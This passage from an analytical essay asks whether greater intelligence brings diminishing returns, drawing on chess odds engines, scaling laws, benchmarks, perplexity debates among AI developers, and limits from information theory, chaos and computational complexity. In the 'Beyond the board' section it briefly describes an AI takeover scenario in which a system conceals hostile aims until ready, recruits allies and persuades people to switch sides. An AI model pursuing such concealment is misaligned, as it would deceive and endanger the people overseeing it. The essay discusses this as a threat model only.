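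Even in slow games the humans had to be very accurate to win. Lichess scores each player's moves against Stockfish's analysis, and all five people who won with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent. Some players lost with more than 90 per cent. A fair slow game requires an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's estimates, so the best humans would be favourites at either handicap if they had enough time. These figures are rough because the field in Jerusalem was small and included many young players whose ratings may lag behind their strength.

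### An engine that expects perfect replies

titotal's result misled people about how much skill can make up for, because Stockfish chose its moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply. In a level game that is sensible. For a player who is a queen down it is a poor policy, since every plan fails against perfect replies and the search has no good reason to prefer a difficult position to an easy one.

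Suppose the side without a queen has two moves. One sets a trap that wins unless the opponent finds a single hidden reply, which wins the game for the opponent at once. The other leads to a slow, simple defeat. An engine that evaluates moves against perfect replies chooses the second, because it delays the loss. But if a human would find the hidden reply only six times in ten, the trap scores 40 per cent and the simple line close to nothing. Kaufman makes the point in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result against the actual opponent.

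Joshi (2025) showed in *Search-contempt* that more thinking can even make this problem worse. He played Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent, first with its ordinary search and then with a modified one. At each position, the modified search examines a few of the opponent's replies in the normal way and records how often it picks each. It then freezes those proportions and keeps drawing the opponent's replies from them, even when deeper analysis shows that some are blunders, while it continues to improve its own moves.

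| Positions examined per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary engine did worse when it searched more than 800 positions because its model of its opponent was wrong. A researcher who tested only that engine would have concluded that the longer search itself was harmful. Once Joshi corrected the model, the decline disappeared, though the gain from each doubling of the search still fell slightly, from about seven percentage points up to 800 positions to about five after that. He reports that the correction added another 150 points to the Leela engines' ratings in online games against people.

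The handicap results therefore correct titotal's estimate of how much missing material a more skilled player can overcome, but they don't refute his main claim. Short time limits explain part of the contrast, since Leela's most impressive results without a queen are in bullet and blitz. A large enough material deficit still decides the game. One near-beginner, who had played about 15 games of chess, took about ten attempts to beat a Leela engine that lacked both bishops and both knights. He suggested that a powerful search helps most when there are many possible moves, and an engine with few pieces has few moves.

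The same improvement in skill has almost no effect on the results of one chess contest and a large effect on those of another. When two leading engines play from the normal starting position, it mostly produces more draws. An odds engine playing a grandmaster wins more games as it improves, because the grandmaster still makes mistakes. Kaufman's team expects its odds engines to keep improving much faster than engines for ordinary chess can.

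### Beyond the board

Outside chess, the more able side often has options that the rules of chess forbid. It can hide its plans, invent a weapon, recruit allies or persuade its opponent's supporters to change sides. titotal lists several of these and agrees they favour the more intelligent side. He adds that this side's disadvantage in resources could be far greater than a missing queen, for instance if an AI system had to fight all the world's armies while depending on people for electricity. One of his readers objected that a chess player knows a game has begun, whereas an AI system with hostile aims could conceal them until it was ready.

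A chess game is also worth exactly one point, however well the winner plays, and two equal players who improve together score no better than before, as with earnings ranks. Engineers who design a better battery are not competing for a fixed number of points, and they can then work on a problem that did not exist before. The flattening of Elo ratings at the top of chess is therefore little reason to expect the same in invention or research, where no rule fixes the best possible result in advance.

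## What AI scaling and benchmarks measure

Chess engines gain less from each further doubling of their computing time, and language models follow a similar pattern. When developers train a model with more computing power, its prediction errors shrink smoothly, but each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last. Benchmark scores also tend to rise quickly for a year or two and then flatten. People often cite both patterns as evidence that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns.

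### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers score these predictions. If a text reads "I really like chocolate" and the model gives "chocolate" a 40 per cent chance after seeing the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

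A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training grows:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the irreducible error, which remains because no predictor could be certain that the next word is "chocolate". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05. Ignoring E, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Another 11 per cent fall requires another tenfold increase, and halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

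These returns diminish steeply, but they concern the first link, from resources to ability. Suppose three models have the losses below, loss fairly measures ability, and a call centre and a drug laboratory both use the models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| Complaints the call centre resolves a day | 200 | 260 | 290 |
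| Promising drugs the laboratory finds a year | 1 | 5 | 40 |

In the call centre, the step from A to B brings 60 more resolved complaints and the step from B to C only 30. In the laboratory, the same two steps bring 4 more drugs and then 35. Returns to ability therefore diminish in the call centre and rise in the laboratory, and the loss figures can't show which to expect because they are the same for both.

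The laboratory also shows how easily people can confuse returns to ability with returns to spending. Model C took ten times as much computing power to train as model B and finds eight times as many drugs. Each unit of computing power therefore yields fewer drugs, although each unit of ability yields more.

Researchers can also skip the loss and relate training compute directly to test results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute if the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed. This helps predict scores, but it combines the first two links, so it can't show what ability contributes.

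A law of this kind also makes scores flatten. Suppose that −ln(accuracy) starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. Accuracy then rises from 37 per cent to 61, 78, 88 and 94. The gains shrink from 24 points to 6 even though the rule stays the same, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

### Tests that fill up

The same thing happens when researchers plot scores against ability. The table below uses the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's capability index, with a steepness of 1. Five systems, equally spaced in ability, take an easier test (difficulty 0) and a harder one (difficulty 4).

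| Ability | Easier test | Gain in points | Harder test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | | 0.2% | |
| 0 | 50% | 38 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 12% | 10 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 | 50% | 38 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 | 88% | 38 |

The last two steps bring the largest gains on the harder test, but someone who saw only the easier test would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, rose faster than even optimists expected. The writer Benjamin Todd had forecast a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but he reported in October that models had reached 94 per cent by September. Later improvements in mathematical ability could therefore add at most six points. This leaves almost no room for the score to reflect an advance such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which Williams reported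 in November.

MMLU, an older benchmark, shows how this misleads people. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, and guessing scores 25 per cent. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 per cent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a system can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

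In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark with spending on research and development. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns and as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

But a gain of 16.1 points was no longer possible in 2025, because GPT-4o had already scored within five points of the limit set by the faulty questions. If the gain of 3.6 points started from GPT-4o's score, it closed about three quarters of the remaining gap, whereas the gain of 16.1 points, starting from GPT-3's score, closed about a third. By that measure, progress sped up. This doesn't prove that returns were rising, because the share of the gap closed is only one choice of scale, but it does show that the shrinking yearly gains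 are no evidence that returns were falling.

El Louadi has better support for saying that developers have had to spend more and more to keep improving their models, as the scaling laws imply. That claim is about the cost of greater ability. Even a perfect version of MMLU would not measure what the extra ability can achieve.

### Small gains in accuracy and long chains of work

A percentage score can also hide improvements that matter a great deal in longer work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a task that has many steps, where one mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. To find the length of chain that it completes half the time, set p^t equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

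t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success on each step | Gain in points | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate raises accuracy by a tenth as much as the previous one, but makes the chain of steps about ten times longer. At high accuracy, the chain's length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of task AI systems can complete could therefore keep doubling at regular intervals while each doubling comes with a smaller gain in accuracy on a single step.

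The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier steps, and that the system never corrects a mistake. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right and then repairs nine in ten of its mistakes is in effect 99.9 per cent accurate, so it can manage 693 steps instead of 69. But if mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the system will manage fewer steps than the formula predicts.

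Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested four sizes of the model Qwen3 and three of Gemma3. All but the smallest version of each were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If it had remained 99 per cent accurate on each turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

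To find out why accuracy had not stayed constant, as assumed, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the models could see. Even with no mistakes in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, and larger models were just as prone to this. Earlier mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

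Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the improvement showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. Combining many answers from a smaller model did not match the benefit of size on this task.

Thinking made an even larger difference when models had to do all the steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning, while its thinking counterpart, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached more than 2,100.

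These results refute the argument that little is left to gain once accuracy on short tasks approaches 100 per cent, but they don't settle whether further spending is worthwhile. If cutting errors tenfold makes the chain ten times longer but takes 100 times the computing power, returns to computing power diminish even though the chain can grow without limit. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of a task may indicate its economic value, since employers often pay people for their time. Their experiments don't test this, and the sum of 2,100 small numbers has little economic value.

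### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take over a range of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. It estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long people take over tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Tadepalli, METR's 2026 figures show the horizon of the leading systems doubling every four to seven months, which means it grows between 3.3-fold and eightfold in a year.

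Time horizons have no maximum, which makes them better than percentage scores for following progress over many years. But testers can run out of long tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. To test month-long horizons, testers need tasks that take skilled people a month, and they have to find people willing to do them.

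The time a task takes a person doesn't measure how much ability it requires. Copying out a telephone directory and designing an experiment might each take eight hours. Tasks of different lengths may also differ in how much expert knowledge they need, so an increase in time horizon from one hour to eight doesn't show which barrier the new system overcame.

Progress can also look steady when measured in doublings but faster and faster when measured in hours. If the horizon doubles every six months, it gains one hour in the six months it takes to go from one hour to two, and 16 hours in the six months it takes to go from 16 to 32. A factory manager who needs a system to finish a 30-hour job without help cares about the hours, while a researcher looking for a change in the pace of progress will usually prefer the doublings.

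### The combined capability index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so harder ones can still distinguish the best systems when scores on older ones approach the maximum. Epoch AI reports scores of 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and almost 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Top scores on MMLU could barely have risen over that period. On the scale that Ho and colleagues originally used, an average year's progress is about as large as the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

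Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only under its S-shaped formula. Its apparent acceleration in 2024 could also have been a false alarm, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record, checked how well each predicted the results of later systems, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

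They applied this to the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined score for mathematics, and a score built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress on the first three had sped up. Two straight lines predicted each of these best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but its results covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed one.

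Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizons, so acceleration in that measure means the horizons began doubling more quickly. If it had used hours instead, even steady doubling would have counted as acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its results. Progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check.

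All these curves plot ability or performance against the date, so they show how fast AI is improving. They don't measure the returns to ability itself. Developers also spend more money, collect more data and employ more researchers each year. A straight line could reflect either constant returns to research with steady effort or falling returns with growing effort.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

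In late 2026 leading developers disagreed publicly about which measure to trust. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models by perplexity, and gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use loss and other measures to set shared safety limits, and not cross one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

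The losses cover a narrow range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 per cent chance, GPT-4 40 per cent and the third model 47 per cent.

Fluent conversation and new mathematics have no common unit, so we can't tell whether the step to one achieved more than the step to the other. We therefore can't conclude that returns are rising because small gains in prediction seem to bring large gains in achievement. Nor could anyone predict the achievements from the losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A contributor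 to an earlier forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, had likewise said of GPT-3 that nothing about a particular loss explains why a model becomes useful there.

The irreducible error adds to the difficulty because nobody knows how large it is for a given text. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, and says that close to this limit a tiny fall in loss could mean a huge gain in intelligence. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the irreducible error is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

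The shape of OpenAI's curve is also open to dispute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports results for 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of the measurement. One concern is that developers now train models on more code, which would help them on this sample in particular.

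gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this part of its training, and when it succeeded, two years of accumulated research and computing power took effect at once. If so, the curve shows a company catching up, and people need not invoke AI systems speeding up their own development to explain it. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used in training. That graph would show whether the first link had changed, which a graph against dates cannot.

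Jared Kaplan, whose team had estimated the scaling law and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only the training that comes before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists some of the reply's examples, with scores on a combined capability index.

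| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Because loss and the index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, no order-preserving change to either scale can make them agree. The two measure different things, and a study of returns could reach different conclusions depending on which one it uses to measure ability.

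Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange the training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Loss does not capture all the progress in AI models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent of that rate). Testing the models on web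 text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. The leading companies' private models may behave differently.

Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

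Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly through reasoning and other later stages of training. Anyone who measured progress by loss alone in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that it had plateaued.

### What a better benchmark would need

To test the second link, from ability to performance, researchers need systems of clearly different ability and a task whose score has no arbitrary maximum. They could ask each system to write the fastest program it can for simulating airflow over a wing, then measure the running time. Running time has a natural unit, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key, which could contain mistakes. If mathematicians can prove a lower limit on the running time, researchers can also report how much room for improvement is left.

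As in the bug-fixing example, the measure of ability has to come from tasks other than programming, and every system needs the same computing budget. Several measures of ability would be better than one, because loss and the capability index give such different results.

Testing the third link, from performance to real-world outcomes, requires an experiment outside the laboratory. A hospital group could randomly assign weak, middling or strong systems to the staff who plan operating theatres at each hospital, then count the operations completed in six months. It would also pay for extra nurses at half of the hospitals using each type of system. If stronger systems helped only where there were extra nurses, nurse staffing would be the bottleneck. If they barely helped anywhere, better planning may have little left to offer.

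The trial is meant to measure how outcomes change with ability. All three systems would be out of date by the time it ended, but old systems can show this as well as new ones, at least within the range of ability they cover.

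## Limits set by information, chaos and computation

A trial like the one in hospitals can only test existing systems. Some arguments for a ceiling, from information theory, the study of chaos and the theory of computation, apply to any reasoner, however able. Each is based on a real obstacle, though usually a narrower one than people think.

### No answer without evidence

Suppose a machine has one of two faults, equally likely, and its only sensor identifies the right one 80 per cent of the time. A mechanic who trusts the sensor will be right 80 per cent of the time, and a brilliant mechanic with no other information can't do better.

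Information theory generalizes this. Let W be the state of the world, D the data, and A the answer that a reasoner works out from the data. The premise is that the reasoner learns about W only through D. Then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; D) is the amount, in bits, by which the data reduce uncertainty about the world on average. This is the data-processing inequality. To derive it, consider D and A together. They tell us at least as much about W as A does alone. But the reasoner made A from D, so anyone who has D learns nothing more about W from A. A alone therefore can't tell us more than D. In the example, the sensor removes 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the fault, so the mechanic's verdict can remove at most 0.28.

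The inequality holds for every reasoner, but D has to include everything the reasoner already knows. A mechanic who knows that this model nearly always develops the first fault will beat 80 per cent. For most real questions, nobody can calculate how much information the evidence and a lifetime's background knowledge together contain.

The inequality also doesn't show how much of that information people already extract. In 2018, researchers at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network correctly identified which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors could only guess, even though such photographs had always contained the information needed to tell them apart.

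### Chollet's ball

Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, and says the ball eventually becomes so round that any improvement is marginal. The idea builds on *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills.

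He accepts that smart people have not quite reached the bound. Machines are also faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of these benefits from external tools. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the rest of the argument is mostly wrong.

A limit on the ratio does not limit skill, because experience can keep growing. If a person learns 80 per cent of what they could from their experience, a perfect reasoner with the same experience would learn only 25 per cent more. But a machine that learns no more efficiently than the person could have a thousand times as much experience.

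Small imperfections can also matter a great deal. A bathroom mirror is smooth enough for shaving but useless for making chips. Noahpinion's article describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high.

Researchers can show that people are near the bound only on a task for which they can calculate the best possible performance. Psychologists have calculated it for some kinds of perception. In 1942 Selig Hecht and colleagues found that people can see a flash when only 5 to 14 cells in the eye each absorb a single particle of light, which leaves little room for improvement. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together. People combined the two senses almost exactly as the best statistical method would.

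Nobody can calculate the best possible performance at scientific reasoning, but researchers could test indirectly how close people come to it. They could give the same set of data to human experts, a middling AI system and the strongest one available. If all three did about equally well, and all improved with more data, people would probably be near the limit for that task. If the strongest system did far better with the same data, as with the eye photographs, people would not be near it. The answer may vary by subject. Smith suspects that nothing could recommend films much better than a thoughtful person, even if machines surpass every mathematician.

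### Choosing what to measure

The data-processing inequality applies to data already collected, but a better reasoner can choose which data to collect. Suppose one of 1,024 components is faulty, and a test can show whether any chosen group contains it. An engineer who tests components one at a time needs about 512 tests on average, while one who tests half of them, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on needs 10. With the same equipment, the second engineer gets about fifty times as much information per test on average.

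There is also a limit to how much choosing better tests can help. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one component among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so every strategy needs at least 10 tests on average. Greater ability can greatly reduce the number of tests until the engineer thinks of halving the group each time, but it can't reduce the average any further after that.

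This partly answers Sosin's objection that a smarter reasoner cannot produce new facts. Thinking alone cannot produce them, but a reasoner who designs better experiments will learn more facts from the same number of experiments.

### When errors double

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even excellent data soon stop being useful for prediction. If errors double every T days, an initial error of e grows after t days to e × 2^(t/T). Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches L. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

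t = T × log₂(L / e)

Halving the initial error therefore adds T days, however small the error already is. The table shows the result if errors double every two days and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 8 units.

| Initial error | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 19.3 |
| 0.001 | 25.9 |

Measurements a thousand times as precise make the forecast useful for just over four times as long. Each tenfold increase in precision adds the same number of days, so returns diminish here but have no ceiling.

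The atmosphere may be less generous than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can observe, they therefore gain less time than before. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving gains 63 per cent as much as the previous one. If the first adds two days, the total is

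2 + 1.26 + 0.79 + ...

which never exceeds 5.4 days. This is a real ceiling, for the same reason as in Walsh's series. Lorenz estimated that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after a little over two weeks.

### The record of weather forecasting

Forecasts have improved at roughly the steady pace the formula suggests. Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Most estimates of the doubling time for errors in large-scale weather range from one to two and a half days. If errors double every 1.5 days, gaining a day of forecast means reducing errors by 37 per cent. Forecasters seem to have achieved about that reduction each decade, with far better satellites and much faster computers. But they also improved their models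 of the atmosphere, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of chaos.

In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed simulations to estimate how much weather forecasts could gain from more accurate starting data. At the time, useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics extended about ten days ahead. The team found that reducing the initial error tenfold would add up to five days. A tenfold reduction is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add up to about a day and a half.

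AI systems have improved weather forecasts quickly. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI system into regular use and reported improvements of up to 20 per cent. If errors double every 1.5 days, cutting them by 20 per cent extends the forecast range by about half a day, or five years' progress at the old rate. That still leaves forecasts well short of the two-week limit.

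Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim have questioned whether that limit exists. In 2025 they adjusted the starting conditions they gave to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut errors at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. Real forecasters can't make these adjustments because they don't know the later weather, so the result shows at most what perfect starting conditions might allow. Even that is uncertain, because GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors grow far too slowly in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, and GraphCast may have the same fault.

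### Control without long forecasts

People often want to control a system rather than predict it far ahead. Suppose a machine's deviation from its proper position doubles every day, and an operator can measure and correct it once a day to within a millimetre. The deviation then never exceeds two millimetres. Without corrections, an initial error of one millimetre would grow to more than a metre in ten days. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system on a regular path. Such small pushes work because small changes in a chaotic system grow quickly, which is also why the system is hard to forecast.

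Robust design is another way to avoid the need for prediction. Engineers who can't forecast next year's floods can build a wall that holds back any flood up to five metres.

These replies show that chaos limits achievement less than it limits prediction, but they don't show that control benefits from great intelligence. A reader of Noahpinion points out that most machines use simple control rules that respond quickly to deviations, and thinks the benefits of AI have so far been marginal even in fusion reactors. Control also requires some means of influencing the system, and nobody yet has a practical way to steer a hurricane.

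### Problems that take too long

Some problems are hard even with all the relevant information. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 assignments. A computer that checked a billion a second could need 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more variables.

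A cleverer method need not check every assignment. But in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. If the hypothesis is true, no reasoner could avoid exponential growth in the number of steps these problems require.

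Computer scientists made similar conjectures about easier problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and researchers believed that nobody could lower either exponent.

Nobody had proved these beliefs. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why he held them. One reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow had judged in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon.

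### What fell in October 2026

AI systems refuted all three conjectures within a month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented methods that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude found the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

OpenAI then announced a method for 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out constants and smaller factors, as

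2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c, and the hypothesis is false. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens without human input.

The practical gains are negligible. For a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is an ordinary exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions). That threshold far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 2^266.

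Someone who expects diminishing returns can therefore point out that far more capable systems removed barely any of the work. But the conjectures implied that no reasoner could ever remove even that much. For decades, the failure of many able people was taken as evidence of a limit on every possible reasoner, but it showed only the limits of those people and their methods.

The first version of a new method is also a poor guide to how far the method will go. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers found several improvements to a new 3SUM algorithm within days. The paper replaces that algorithm with one that takes about five pages to explain, and the simpler approach also refutes a related conjecture about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

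One discovery could also speed up many other tasks. Researchers had spent years proving statements of the form "a faster method for problem B would give a faster method for problem A", usually as evidence that B was hard. Once there was a faster method for B, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain, those proofs gave faster methods for A. The new algorithm improved methods for comparing branching structures, such as those of RNA molecules, and for many other problems. That one insight brought larger returns because researchers had already proved so many of these links.

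### Limits that AI has proved

AI systems have also proved that some limits are real. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools. By August 2026 researchers had reduced the exponent to 2.37117, and in October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch writes that he thought 2.25 might be the best possible value but never considered that anyone might prove it. In November OpenAI proved it by showing that any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

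For methods of that kind, greater intelligence can never lower the exponent below 2.25. By August, researchers had covered 84 per cent of the distance from 3 to 2.25. For tables with a million rows, closing the remaining gap of 0.12 would reduce the number of steps fivefold, if constants are ignored. So even with a proven limit, how close researchers are to it depends on whether progress is measured by the exponent or by the number of steps. Programs that work directly on the binary digits might still do better, since the proof doesn't cover them.

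### Why P versus NP remains open

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most about n^k steps, where n is the size of the input and k is fixed. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same.

The refutation for 3-SAT doesn't settle the question, because the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The result also doesn't help equally with every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n places. That problem still takes roughly 2^n steps in the worst case, because translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

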